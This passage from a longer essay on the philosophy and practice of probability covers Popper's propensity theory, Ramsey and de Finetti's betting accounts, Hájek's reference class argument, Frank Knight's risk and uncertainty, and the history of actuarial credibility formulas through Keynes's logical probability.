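Karl Popper rejected the first premise. In the 1950s he proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set of conditions to produce a result. He imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still 1/4, yet anyone would say that a six has a probability of 1/6 on each throw of the fair die. A frequency theorist could answer that those throws belong in a separate series. Popper replied that anyone who says this has conceded the argument, because the probability then depends on the conditions that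 produce the throws. If so, the conditions can have a propensity even when they occur only once.

The main objection is that somebody has to say which conditions count. Fetzer, who prefers Popper's theory to Reichenbach's, gives the example of the morning his car would not start. He could list endless details about the event, such as that the car was a red 1970 Audi with a Kentucky licence plate, that it stood in a wooden garage, that the weather was misty, and that he was wearing a flannel overshirt. Damp in the distributor may have mattered, but the overshirt presumably did not. On his account, the propensity depends only on the factors that can influence the outcome, and their number may be finite.

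Popper's theory improves on counting because it gives a principle for deciding which facts to leave out. But applying it to Mr. X requires knowing everything that affects whether he lives another year. If those conditions fully determine the outcome, as Bernoulli believed, his propensity to die is either 0 or 1. Otherwise, it may be somewhere in between, but that exact combination will hardly occur again, so no record can test the figure. The theory gives "the probability that this dam fails" a meaning but doesn't give an analyst a way to find the number. An engineer who traces the ways a dam might fail is at least looking for the relevant conditions.

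### The betting accounts

Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also rejected the first premise, but they treated probability as a person's degree of belief. Ramsey was a young Cambridge philosopher when he wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926. According to Zabell's *Symmetry and its Discontents* (2005), he began by disposing of the positions of Venn and Keynes, the two his audience was certain to know. He set the frequency theory aside and asked how to measure partial belief.

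Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which an observer can measure from the bets and other options a person accepts. The essay *The Next Swan* retells a case in which a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the way but could go and ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by 60 minutes, and he is willing to spend up to 12 minutes asking. If p is his confidence in his choice of road, his expected loss from not asking is (1 − p) × 60 minutes. He is indifferent when this equals 12 minutes, so p is 0.8, a number that has a meaning even though he will pass this crossroads only once.

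De Finetti defined a person's probability by the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet. If Ann gives a boxer a 40% chance of winning, then £40 is her fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if he wins. Suppose she also gives him a 30% chance of winning by a knockout and a 20% chance of winning some other way. Each figure is plausible, but together they are incoherent because the two ways of winning add up to 50%, not 40%. An opponent can sell her a knockout ticket for £30 and an "other win" ticket for £20, and buy a "win" ticket from her for £40, so that she has paid £50 and received £40.

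| Result of the fight | Ann collects | Ann pays out | Ann's total, including the £10 she is already down |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wins by a knockout | £100 | £100 | −£10 |
| He wins some other way | £100 | £100 | −£10 |
| He does not win | £0 | £0 | −£10 |

If she raises the chance of a win to 50%, the loss disappears, but if she raises it to 60%, the opponent reverses all the trades and she again loses £10 whatever happens. Ramsey described such a person as having "a book made against him by a cunning better". A person is open to a sure loss of this kind if, and only if, their odds break the rules of probability.

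One objection is that real people can refuse to bet, or care less about the second £100 than the first. Ramsey knew this and based his own measurements on preferences between outcomes, using money only as an illustration. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he went further and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Leonard Savage later developed a full set of axioms along similar lines.

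The main objection is that coherence allows almost any probability. Ann could give the boxer a 5%, 50% or 99% chance, as long as her other figures are consistent with it. The five engineers at the dam disagreed widely, but all of them could be coherent. So could a sixth who put the chance of failure at 1 in 2 and the chance of survival at 1 in 2.

De Finetti accepted this, and in 1974 he declared that probability does not exist, by which he meant outside people's minds. He also showed how records can bring people's probabilities closer together. If someone thinks the order of results in an endless series is irrelevant, then to be coherent she must bet as if the series had an unknown frequency that she learns about from each result. If neither of two such people has ruled out the frequency they are seeing, they will usually end up with similar odds after enough shared observations, but a single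 dam will not provide enough.

Ramsey wanted more than consistency, and he judged a habit of belief by how often it leads to the truth. If a person sees that a toadstool is yellow, he wrote, the best degree of belief that it is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The advice is sensible, but the toadstool may also be small and grow under an oak, and then the person again has to choose which class of toadstools to count.

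### Hájek's argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek generalised this point in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). He argued that every interpretation of probability, not just the frequency theories usually criticised for it, either faces a version of the problem or gives too little guidance. Laplace had to choose a list of equally possible cases. Carnap's degree of confirmation changes with the evidence, and Popper's propensities change with the conditions. De Finetti avoids the problem by taking Mr. X's probability of death to be whatever a coherent person believes it to be, but this gives the person no guidance on what to believe. If de Finetti's followers add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

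Hájek responded by treating all probability as conditional. Mr. X has one probability of dying given that he is an insured man of forty, and another given that he also smokes. Hájek's account needs no unconditional probability of his death. This explains how all of John Smith's rates can be correct, but it doesn't tell Smith's doctor which one to use, and Hájek acknowledged that this practical problem remains. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief still has to decide which objective facts about the patient should determine it.

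### What the refusal means for risk estimates

Von Mises's objection applies equally to all three of the council's figures if each is supposed to be the probability that this dam fails this year, so it does not favour estimates from records over estimates from models or experts. The 1 in 5,000 is based on 10,000 dam-years of records, but those records are of other dams. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark later raised related doubts about what an official earthquake probability means.

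A frequency theorist can still accept the three figures as long-run frequencies in a series of similar dams or years, but not as probabilities for this dam in this year. Refusing to give this dam a probability doesn't imply that the council should leave it alone. Von Mises denied that Mr. X has a probability of dying this year, but that gives Mr. X no reason to cancel his life insurance. Venn even allowed a rough comparison between a frequency and a belief that isn't based on a series. Suppose the post office loses one letter in a million, and the owner of a missing letter wonders whether the post office lost it or his servant stole it. He has no statistics on the servant, but he can ask whether his belief in the man's dishonesty is greater than one in a million. Venn called this test exceedingly rough, but better than none.

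## What did Frank Knight mean by his three kinds of probability?

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) divided probabilities into three kinds according to how people arrive at them. Economists still disagree about what he meant by the third. People in business often have to decide without statistics, like Venn's letter owner wondering about his servant, and Knight thought this explained why some of them make a profit. The book grew out of an essay that took second place in a 1917 dissertation competition. Emmett, in *Reconsidering Frank Knight's Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, recounts that Knight's "minor corrections" took four years and included expanding the material on uncertainty.

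### Why profit needed an explanation

A business agrees in advance what it will pay for labour, land and materials, and sells its product later. If everyone could foresee the selling price, competing employers would bid up wages and rents until costs equalled that price, and nobody would make a profit. Knight concluded that profit depends on people's imperfect knowledge of the future.

Not all ignorance has this effect. No one can tell which champagne bottles will burst in the cellar, but if a producer fills 100,000 bottles a year and 2% of them burst, he loses close to 2,000 every year. He can add their cost to the price of the rest, as he does with wages. The owner of a single warehouse cannot average out fires in this way, but an insurer with thousands of customers can do it for him. If the warehouse is worth £100,000 and has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a year, the owner can insure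 it for £200 plus the insurer's expenses. His competitors pay similar premiums, so the danger of fire becomes an ordinary cost and gives nobody a profit. Knight therefore needed a kind of uncertainty that people could not remove by pooling cases.

### Dice, fires and a factory

Knight called his three kinds "probability situations". In a priori probability, the cases are "completely identical except for really indeterminate factors", as with throws of a perfect die. He thought it would be ridiculous to throw such a die a few hundred thousand times to find the chance of a six. Anyone can calculate that it is 1/6, and no run of results would change that. Knight thought business people almost never meet this kind of probability. One exception he gave was bonds that a borrower picks by lot for early repayment, a chance that German bondholders often insured against.

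Statistical probability comes from counting how often something has happened, in cases that nobody can break down into equally probable alternatives. Knight's example was the chance that a building will burn. He thought calculating this from general principles would be as ridiculous as gathering statistics on the die. He also thought that the chance of a six on the next throw is "really" one in six, but that no one would confidently say the same of any figure for one building on one day. The figure for fires describes a group of buildings, and von Mises later made the same point about the death rate for Mr. X.

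Knight's third kind of probability is the estimate, for which he saw "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". He imagined a manufacturer deciding whether to invest heavily in expanding his factory. The manufacturer measures what he can, but he has no equally possible cases to count and no record of enough similar expansions, so he relies on his own judgment of how the expansion will turn out.

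Knight thus separated the three kinds by how well people can group cases into classes. Throws of a die form a perfect class, buildings form a rough one, and the manufacturer's decision belongs to no useful class. Knight saw a paradox in the idea of a perfect class. Actuaries keep dividing their classes to make the members more alike, but if men were exactly alike and in the same circumstances, they would presumably all die at once or all survive, leaving no probability to measure. To avoid this result for dice, Knight supposed that some of the factors behind a throw are undetermined in nature. He admitted that he could not prove this and appealed to common sense. He credited the view to Cournot, although Cournot held that even chance events have causes.

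Knight also wrote that there are "all gradations" between a nearly uniform group of fire hazards and a unique act of judgment. For example, anyone willing to accept loose similarities could count how many factory expansions have succeeded. Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, found an elementary confusion in this scheme, and the blog post *Risk versus Uncertainty in Frank Knight's Thought* (2014) summarises his argument. Knight placed a priori probability, statistical probability and estimates on a single scale, but he also said that people know a priori probabilities before any trial and statistical ones only afterwards. This is a difference in kind, because an actuary who refines a class of buildings still has to count fires. Runde's objection implies that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, which separates counting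 fires from judging a factory expansion, is only a matter of degree. The sharper difference is between dice and fires, both of which Knight classed as risk.

### An estimate of an estimate

Knight thought the manufacturer judges how the expansion will turn out, and then judges how likely that estimate is to be right. The manufacturer's decision depends on both, so he may do nothing if he expects a large gain but has little confidence in that expectation.

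Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, suggest that the original estimate may be a rough survey of what could happen, with no number attached. Knight allowed that it could also be a probability. Knight wrote in his next chapter that the uncertainty a person feels may then be the product of two ratios. Suppose the manufacturer gives the expansion a 3/4 chance of success and thinks there is a 4/5 chance that this figure is right. The product is 3/5. But this leaves out the possibility that his figure is wrong and the expansion succeeds anyway. If he would give it an even chance in that case, the full calculation is

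4/5 × 3/4 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 7/10

Knight's product is therefore too low to be the probability of success, though it shows how doubt about an estimate can weaken a person's confidence.

Knight explained the 4/5 by arguing that people can form a class from one person's decisions in all sorts of situations, even if each decision is unlike the others. If a manager's forecasts about new shops, new machines and new staff have proved right 16 times out of 20, his employer has some reason to trust the next one. Knight thought that an astounding number of decisions rest on assessments like this, although people rarely put them in definite figures. Firms choose and pay their managers on this basis, and he wrote that "business judgment is chiefly judgment of men". This weakens his claim that estimates have no basis for classification. He defended the claim by arguing that nobody can separate the quality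 of a manager's judgment from luck precisely enough to calculate a true probability.

### Fisher's single kind of probability

Knight was arguing against another American economist, Irving Fisher, when he insisted on two judgments. Fisher (1906) had argued in *The Nature of Capital and Income* that "chance is always an estimate" and that it measures ignorance. In one of his examples, a man hides a coin in his hand and asks his neighbour for the chance that heads is up. The neighbour says one half. The man then looks at the coin, sees heads and asks again without showing it. The neighbour still says one half, although the man is now certain. Fisher thought a gold mine was similar, because the ore is either there or not. A geologist and an ordinary buyer give different chances of finding it because they know different things.

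Fisher regarded an insurer's statistics as data for someone's estimate of the chances, not as the chances themselves. An insurance examiner also looks at the particular building or ship before settling on an estimate. In Fisher's view, even the 1 in 36 chance of a double six depends on someone's opinion that each die is equally likely to land on any face. He rejected Venn's long-run definition of probability as circular. A fair coin could land heads a million times in a row, so we can say only that the frequency of heads will probably approach one half, and this uses probability to define probability.

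Knight replied with an urn of red and black balls. Someone who knows only that it holds both colours has to bet at even odds. Someone who looks inside without counting the balls can estimate the chance, and someone who counts them knows it exactly. Knight thought it was a mistake to treat these three states of knowledge as the same. He also held that people who toss a fair coin know there is no reason for it to favour heads, which is more than not knowing of one.

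Fisher could accept all of this and say that the person who counted has a better-informed estimate. He was mainly explaining what a probability means, while Knight was mainly describing what it is based on. Fisher later acknowledged in *The Theory of Interest* that most economic risks are harder to measure than those in games of chance or insurance. The two men did disagree about the die, because Fisher saw no uncertainty in the actual world of events and Knight thought there was some.

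### Did Knight deny that estimates have probabilities?

Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty, which covers a priori and statistical probability, and kept "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure, which covers estimates. He added that the terms "objective" and "subjective" probability would also do. He thought the difference hardly matters to someone making an isolated decision, because a person who feels 75% confident will act the same way whatever the confidence is based on. It matters for the economy because firms can pool risks and turn them into costs, while someone has to bear the remaining uncertainty. Knight thought this explained the entrepreneur's profit.

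Many economists have taken Knight to mean that people facing uncertainty have no probabilities. Langlois and Cosgel trace this reading to Milton Friedman, who thought Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid. In a passage that Mises Wire reproduces, Friedman proposed treating people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every possible event, so that uncertainty in this sense would never arise.

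LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that this was a misreading. They thought Knight accepted that people always act as if they have subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. One cause of collapse is moral hazard, where people take less care once insured. Another is adverse selection, where those with the worst prospects are the most eager to buy insurance. For example, a manufacturer insured against a failed expansion would have less reason to make it succeed, and manufacturers with doubtful plans would be the first to apply.

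Other economists maintain that Knight did deny such probabilities. In SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, John Kay and Mervyn King reply to LeRoy and Singell that Knight and Keynes rejected the idea that people have subjective probabilities for everything, and that rational people do not bet on most things. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, argues that Knight's estimates do not count as a probability measure because nothing objective determines them. Knight's text is unclear enough to allow this disagreement. LeRoy and Singell, quoted in Bhidé's *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, sympathize with readers who decide that "Knight simply had no very clear idea of what he was talking about".

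Knight was fairly clear about numbers, though. He wrote that "a judgment of probability is actually made in such cases", a fact he thought could hardly be overemphasised, and said that the judgment takes the form of a fraction. But he also called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgment is correct. He therefore accepted that the manufacturer has a number in mind but denied that it measures anything beyond the manufacturer's confidence. Unlike de Finetti later, he did not require such numbers to be coherent, so Zappia has a point that they may not qualify as probabilities in the modern sense.

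LeRoy and Singell are right that Knight's uncertainty is hard to insure, but Knight's main reason was that each situation is too unusual to group with others. Moral hazard can arise even when cases are easy to group, since a fire insurer may cover thousands of similar buildings and still worry about arson. Langlois and Cosgel make the same point about used cars. Sellers know better than buyers which cars are bad, but everyone agrees on what a bad car is. In their view, Knightian uncertainty arises because people cannot list everything that might happen.

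This fits Knight's remark that profit would disappear if people knew all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. But the remark gives two conditions, and uncertainty remains if either fails. The manufacturer may know that his expansion will either make or lose money but have no similar expansions to count. By "instances" Knight usually meant repeated cases, such as throws or buildings. When he mentioned events so revolutionary that nobody expects them, he added them to a list "for completeness".

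Insurance practice is also less tidy than Knight's terms suggest. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia report that some economists cite Lloyd's of London, which insures very unusual risks, as proof that every uncertainty is insurable. Knight had a partial answer, because he thought even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them by almost any similarity. An underwriter who takes on many unlike risks might do reasonably well without knowing the probability of any one of them.

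### Knight's classes and the modern ones

Knight's statistical probability is close to the modern frequency estimate, and it depends in the same way on someone's choice of similar cases.

Knight's a priori probability relies on symmetry, as Bernoulli's did, so it is not a model-based estimate. He had no separate class for calculations like the one that combined the flood with the jammed gate. He said that a little theoretical treatment could supplement the statistics on business hazards, but he did not develop the idea.

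Knight's estimates are close to modern expert judgment. *Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2010) shows that Knight anticipated several themes of later psychological research, including the difference between intuition and deliberate reasoning and the greater accuracy of combined judgments. But a modern analyst calls a probability judgment-based because a person supplied the number, whereas Knight called it an estimate because there was no adequate class of similar cases. If an engineer gives a figure for an ordinary dam from memory, without checking the plentiful records, the figure is judgment-based even though Knight would have classed the case as a risk.

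Knight knew that people also mix these methods. He observed that insurers define their groups as accurately as they can, then adjust the rate for a particular building's special circumstances, which are "practically always present".

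## How did insurers combine records with judgment?

When Knight described in 1921 how insurers adjust a group's rate to fit one building, American actuaries already had a formula for part of that adjustment. The formula gives a customer's own record a weight from 0 to 1, called the credibility factor, based on how far that record can be trusted. The rest of the weight goes to the record of similar customers.

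### Halley's life table

The astronomer Edmond Halley showed insurers how to estimate risk from frequencies. The London tallies that Graunt used didn't include ages at death, and the city's burials far exceeded its births because so many newcomers died there. Breslau, a linen town in Silesia, attracted few strangers and recorded the age of everyone who died. In *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind* (1693), Halley used five years of Breslau's records to work out how many people of each age lived there. Bellhouse (2011), in *A new look at Halley's life table*, calls his table arguably the first in the world based on population data.

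The table shows 567 people aged 25 and 560 aged 26. Seven of the 567 die within a year, so the odds that a person of 25 survives the year are 80 to 1. Halley put the odds at 100 to 1 for a man of 20 and 38 to 1 for a man of 50, and thought the price of life insurance should depend on these odds. At those odds, £100 of cover for one year costs about £1 at age 20 and £2.56 at age 50, before expenses. He also priced annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year for life. At 6% interest, he valued an annuity of £1 a year for a child of ten at £13.44, while the English government was selling such annuities for about £7.

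Even this table involved some judgment. Far fewer people had died in their mid-teens than at the ages on either side. Halley attributed the dip to chance, thought that 20 years of data would have removed it, and smoothed it out. He had also heard that about 1% of the boys at a London charity school died each year, which agreed with the smoothed figure.

Insurers were slow to follow him. A Society of Actuaries study text describes two companies that began selling one-year life cover in 1721 at rule-of-thumb rates.

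### Manual, experience and judgment rating

Textbooks on property and casualty insurance, which covers damage, injuries and legal liability, traditionally describe three ways to set a price. In manual rating, or class rating, the insurer charges the average rate listed in a manual for the customer's class. This suits large numbers of similar risks, such as houses or small shops. In experience rating, the insurer raises or lowers the class rate according to the customer's own claims. This works for customers with fairly frequent claims, such as large factories. In judgment rating, an underwriter sets the price from knowledge of the particular case because there is no adequate class or record. Marine insurers long priced ships and cargoes this way.

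The Swiss motor tariff of 1963 is a simple example of experience rating. As Bühlmann describes it in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1966), a new car owner started at grade 9 and paid the basic premium for the car's horsepower. Each accident moved the owner up three grades, and each accident-free year down one. Drivers near the bottom of the scale paid 60% of the basic premium, and those near the top paid 280%.

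The three methods overlapped in practice. Whitney admitted in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) that most class rates for workers' injuries rested on too little data and that judgment had supplemented many of them. Insurers also used schedule rating, in which an inspector visited the plant and adjusted the rate for its physical condition. One of Whitney's colleagues suggested treating the schedule as a finer set of classes. If an inspector grades three features of a machine shop from one to five, there are 125 possible classes. This is the reference class problem again, since few of them would contain enough shops to estimate a frequency.

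### Mowbray's test for a dependable rate

Between 1911 and 1920, American states began requiring employers to insure their workers against injury, and insurers had to set rates with hardly any American data. In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), the actuary Albert Mowbray asked how many workers an insurer must observe before it can trust the resulting rate. He called a rate dependable if it had a high probability of being close to the true one. In his main example, he required a 90% probability that the rate was within 10% of the true one.

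If q is the yearly chance that a worker has an accident, and k is the permitted error, his formula for the number of workers is

n = 2 × (1.16 / k)² × (1 − q) / q

The 1.16 comes from a table of the normal curve and corresponds to the 90%. For injuries causing temporary disability, q was 0.0552 and the insurer needed 4,605 workers. For deaths, q was 0.0006 and it needed 448,264. Each group would have roughly 250 to 270 accidents of the relevant kind in a year, so the test depends on the number of accidents rather than the number of workers.

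Few classes had nearly half a million workers, so Mowbray relaxed the standard for deaths, which made up only about a sixth of the total cost, and allowed a 60% error there. This lowered the required number of workers to 12,452. He described the permitted error as arbitrary, but halving it quadruples the number of workers required. He also warned that a dependable rate could go out of date, for instance if workers gradually became more willing to claim.

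Actuaries later gave partial weight to records that fell short of the full standard. One common rule set the weight at the square root of the share of required data available, so a quarter of the data received a weight of one half. The textbook chapter *Credibility theory* calls this approach limited fluctuation credibility. Its weakness is that it accounts only for how much the customer's record fluctuates, and not for how good a guide the class rate is. A class rate is a much better guide to a customer in a uniform class than in a mixed one.

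### Whitney's formula

Albert Whitney's committee dealt with that weakness in 1918. Suppose a machine shop has had more accidents than average. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, the difference would be luck and the insurer should ignore it, but if some were much more dangerous than others, the bad record would probably reflect a real danger.

Whitney assumed that the true accident rates of employers in a class follow a bell curve around the class average. For each possible true rate, he multiplied the probability that an employer in the class has that rate by the probability that such an employer would produce the observed record. This is Bayes' theorem, with the bell curve for the class as the prior. He then found the most probable true rate. Mowbray objected that insurance depends on averages, so the committee should use the average of the possible rates instead. Whitney agreed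 in principle but kept the most probable rate because it was easier to calculate.

The exact answer required solving a cubic equation, which he replaced with an approximation:

new rate = class rate + z × (own rate − class rate)

z = Pn / (Pn + K)

Pn is the number of accidents that the class rate predicts for an employer of this size. A large employer has a high Pn, so z is close to 1 and the employer's own record largely determines the rate. For a small employer, z is close to 0.

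K should depend on how much employers in the class really differ, but measuring this for every class was not feasible. The committee tried several general rules and checked the resulting rates against underwriters' judgment. Whitney concluded that "in practice K must be determined by judgment". The formula thus combined two frequencies, with weights set by judgment.

### Bailey's defence of prior knowledge

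Many statisticians of the next generation disapproved of this reasoning because it used information from outside the observations. The American actuary Arthur Bailey was taught the same view at university but changed his mind after years of pricing insurance for workers' injuries. According to Goldman's *Bayes' Gift*, Bailey decided that only a "suicidal" actuary would use R. A. Fisher's method of maximum likelihood. This method picks the rate that makes the observed record most probable. For the many businesses that make no claims in a given period, that rate is zero, so the insurer would charge them nothing towards their future accidents.

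Bailey (1950) complained that textbook methods assumed nobody knew anything before the observations. An insurer revising a rate already has the old one and wants to know how far the new facts should change it. In his 1950 paper *Credibility Procedures*, Bailey wrote that the insurer's earlier expectation might rest on other data, prior knowledge or reasonable assumptions. He connected the actuaries' formulas to Laplace's version of Bayes' theorem.

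Richard von Mises had refused to give Mr. X a probability of dying, but in a written comment in *Discussion of Papers Read at the May 22, 1950 Meeting*, he accepted prior and posterior probabilities as the basis of statistical inference. He suggested calling them "over-all" and "inferred" probabilities. A frequency theorist can accept an insurer's prior when it describes a real collection, such as the spread of accident rates among all the machine shops the insurer covers. A prior that rests only on reasonable assumptions is harder to fit into von Mises's theory.

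### What k measures

The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the formula without Whitney's bell curve. Bühlmann's paper for a 1965 colloquium, also titled *Experience Rating and Credibility* and published in 1967, looks for the weighted average of the class rate and the customer's own record that has the smallest expected squared error. The weight on the customer's record is

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of years in the record, and k is the year-to-year variance that chance produces in a single customer's results, divided by the variance in true rates across customers. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

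Suppose that delivery firms have accidents with 5% of their vans in an average year, and that one firm has averaged 10% over four years. A firm's yearly figure typically lands about 7 percentage points from its own long-run rate, for a variance of 48. Firms' long-run rates typically differ from the class average by 2 points, for a variance of 4. So k = 48/4 = 12, and

Z = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

blended rate = 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 5% = 6.25%

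The expected squared error is Z² × 48/4 + (1 − Z)² × 4, where Z is the weight given to the firm's own record. Using the class rate alone gives an error of 4, and using the firm's own record alone gives 12. The error is lowest, at 3, when Z is 0.25.

k can also be read as a number of years. The class rate counts for as much as 12 years of the firm's own record, so if the firm continued at 10% for 12 years, the two would have equal weight and the rate would be 7.5%. If firms' true rates differed by 4 points instead of 2, k would be only 3, and four years at 10% would already raise the rate to about 7.9%. The estimate for the dam's spillway gate followed the same arithmetic, with k set at 20 trials.

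Bühlmann's figures for Swiss motorists imply a k of about 6.5 years, which is how long a driver had to drive before their own accident record should count as much as the average for everyone else.

His derivation replaced Whitney's guess at K with two quantities that an insurer could in principle measure, but he added that nobody had yet worked out how to estimate them directly from data.

### Longley-Cook and the colliding airliners

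Laurence Longley-Cook, chief actuary of the Insurance Company of North America, had to estimate a risk for which he had no suitable record. Goldman recounts that at a Christmas party in 1954 the company's chief executive asked him for the chance that two passenger planes would collide in mid-air. Longley-Cook looked up data on airline accidents in general and replied in writing on 6 January 1955 that, if other conditions stayed the same, the company could reasonably expect "anything from 0 to 4" such collisions in the next ten years. He advised against ignoring the danger when setting prices and said reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) seemed essential.

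On 30 June 1956, less than eighteen months later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard (PropertyCasualty360, 2008). *Actuaries as Heroes* (Jaffe, 2013) mistakenly dates the accident to 1957. On 16 December 1960, two more airliners collided over New York, killing 128 people aboard and six on the ground, according to the FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*.

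Jaffe and Goldman both credit Bayesian ideas for the forecast, but the passages they quote contain no calculation. Gesmann (2015) offers a reconstruction in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*. He treats each year as a trial, assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then updates on five years without a collision. The resulting yearly probability is 1/7, the same as Laplace's sunrise rule gives for an event that has failed to happen five times running. There is a 95% chance that the true probability is below 39%, which Gesmann rounds to 40%, or four collisions in ten years.

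The match depends on counting in years. If we apply the same method to 60 months without a collision, the upper limit is nearly six collisions in ten years. Longley-Cook also knew more than five yearly counts of zero. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1958 that almost seventy collisions had involved civil aircraft between 1950 and the Grand Canyon accident, though none before that accident involved passenger planes. Someone with access to such figures could see that aircraft did collide and that airliners were becoming more numerous.

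Two collisions fell well within his range, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy. If the true average had been one every twenty years, the result would still almost certainly have been between 0 and 4. Conditions also changed. HistoryNet reports that after the Grand Canyon accident the United States spent nearly $250 million modernising air traffic control and set up the Federal Aviation Administration. The range was still good enough for its purpose, because any answer above zero was a reason to charge for the risk and buy reinsurance. Longley-Cook later called credibility theory a cornerstone of actuarial science for this kind of insurance in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962).

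### Hurricane models

Credibility formulas are little help with hurricanes. Mowbray warned that his test did not cover catastrophes, and Whitney's theory excluded them. Both assumed that accidents happen independently, but one storm can damage thousands of insured houses. The class record is also poor, because a whole coast may go decades without a severe storm.

In the 1980s a few specialists began to calculate these losses by simulation. Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research, one of the first firms to sell such models, in 1987. A hurricane model works in four steps:

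1. It generates thousands of years of imaginary storms, using the frequency, strength and paths of past ones.
2. It calculates the wind speed at each insured building.
3. It converts the wind speed into damage, depending on how the building is constructed.
4. It applies the terms of each policy to find what the insurer would pay.

If losses exceed $2 billion in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than that in a year.

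Few insurers relied on the results at first. Many estimated hurricane losses from their own claims over the previous few decades, when Florida had been fairly lucky. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami and cost insurers about $15 billion, far more than most had thought possible from one storm. Several companies failed. Soon after landfall, Clark's firm had told its clients that losses might exceed $13 billion. Insurers and reinsurers widely adopted the models in the following years, and in 1995 Florida created a commission to review those used to set hurricane rates.

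This gave insurers a true model-based estimate, which the traditional list of three rating methods lacked. The estimate still depends on records and judgment. The model's storms are based on a historical record with few very strong hurricanes, and engineers have to judge how a type of roof will behave in winds that hardly any such roof has faced.

### Professional judgment

American actuaries now work under written standards on the use of data, models and judgment. Under the standard on credibility, which the Actuarial Standards Board extended to life insurance in 2013, they should use professional judgment to choose a procedure, and may assign full, partial or no credibility to a set of data without a rigorous mathematical model. The standard on modelling, in effect since 2020, requires an actuary who relies on someone else's model to make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose,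 how it works in general, and its main strengths and limitations. The revised standard on catastrophe models, which followed in 2021, also requires the actuary to consider whether the people who developed the model are experts in the field and whether other experts seriously disagree with them.

In most of this work, judgment filled gaps in the data. Halley used it to smooth the death rates of teenagers, and Whitney's committee used it to choose K. When underwriters priced an unusual cargo by judgment alone, the result was closer to what Knight called an estimate. Insurers had a practical reason to combine records with judgment, since an actuary could correct a poor first guess at a class rate as claims came in.

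Bühlmann defended this in his 1966 paper. His formula requires an actuary to know how customers' true rates are spread. If the actuary could not work this out from the company's own policies, Bühlmann was willing to use "informed underwriting judgment". He knew that many statisticians would call this unscientific, but replied that actuaries had never managed without subjective judgments, and gave as examples death rates in old age, unusual risks and the danger of many claims arriving together. He also claimed that actuaries made better decisions when they included their feelings about an uncertainty in the calculation, but he gave no supporting figures.

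## When is it reasonable to refuse to give a number?

Bühlmann thought actuaries should turn their judgment into figures even when they had little data. Keynes (1921) had argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value. His book came out in the same year as Knight's, but he was less interested in business than in what someone can justifiably believe from a body of evidence.

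### Probability as a relation to evidence

On this interpretation, a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. If knowing h justifies believing a to degree α, then a/h = α. Keynes thought it made no more sense to call a conclusion "probable" without saying on what evidence than to call a town "distant" without saying from where. When new evidence arrives, the conclusion has a new probability relative to that evidence, but the old probability still holds relative to the old evidence, just as a town three miles from a traveller's starting point is still three miles from that point after he arrives.

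Keynes held that the degree of belief a person's evidence justifies is a matter of logic, not opinion, although what evidence they have depends on their circumstances. He could not define this relation between evidence and belief in simpler terms, and relied on people to recognise it. He thought the justified degree of belief had a numerical value only in special cases, chiefly where the evidence divides the possibilities into equally probable alternatives.

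### Underwriters, a beauty contest and an umbrella

Keynes argued that underwriters at Lloyd's of London could name a price for almost any risk without putting a number on its probability. A premium shows only that the underwriter thinks the risk is smaller than the premium. In August 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60% to cover a loss if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidency, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. A broker who sold £100 of cover on each man would collect £110 and pay out £100, whichever of them won. He needed no opinion about the election, and if many people wanted cover against Wilson, he would raise that rate without thinking Wilson's chances had improved.

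The rates for the *Waratah*, a ship that vanished off South Africa in 1909, looked even more arbitrary. They rose when nameless wreckage turned up, and fell when people remembered that a ship had once drifted for two months in similar circumstances and survived. Keynes doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would have reached the same figure. Their disagreement alone wouldn't prove that there was no correct figure, since both might have reasoned badly. His better argument was that nobody had ever suggested even an impractical method for calculating one.

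He also described a court case from 1911. The *Daily Express* had run a beauty contest in which 6,000 women sent photographs, readers' votes reduced the field to 50, and the actor Seymour Hicks was to choose 12 winners. One finalist did not get a reasonable opportunity to attend the selection. She sued for the loss of her chance of winning, and a jury awarded her £100. An appeal judge put the average finalist's chance at about one in four. But this woman had come first in her district, which improved her chances by an unknown amount, and the result also depended heavily on Hicks's taste. Keynes thought the court could apply the average only by ignoring part of the evidence.

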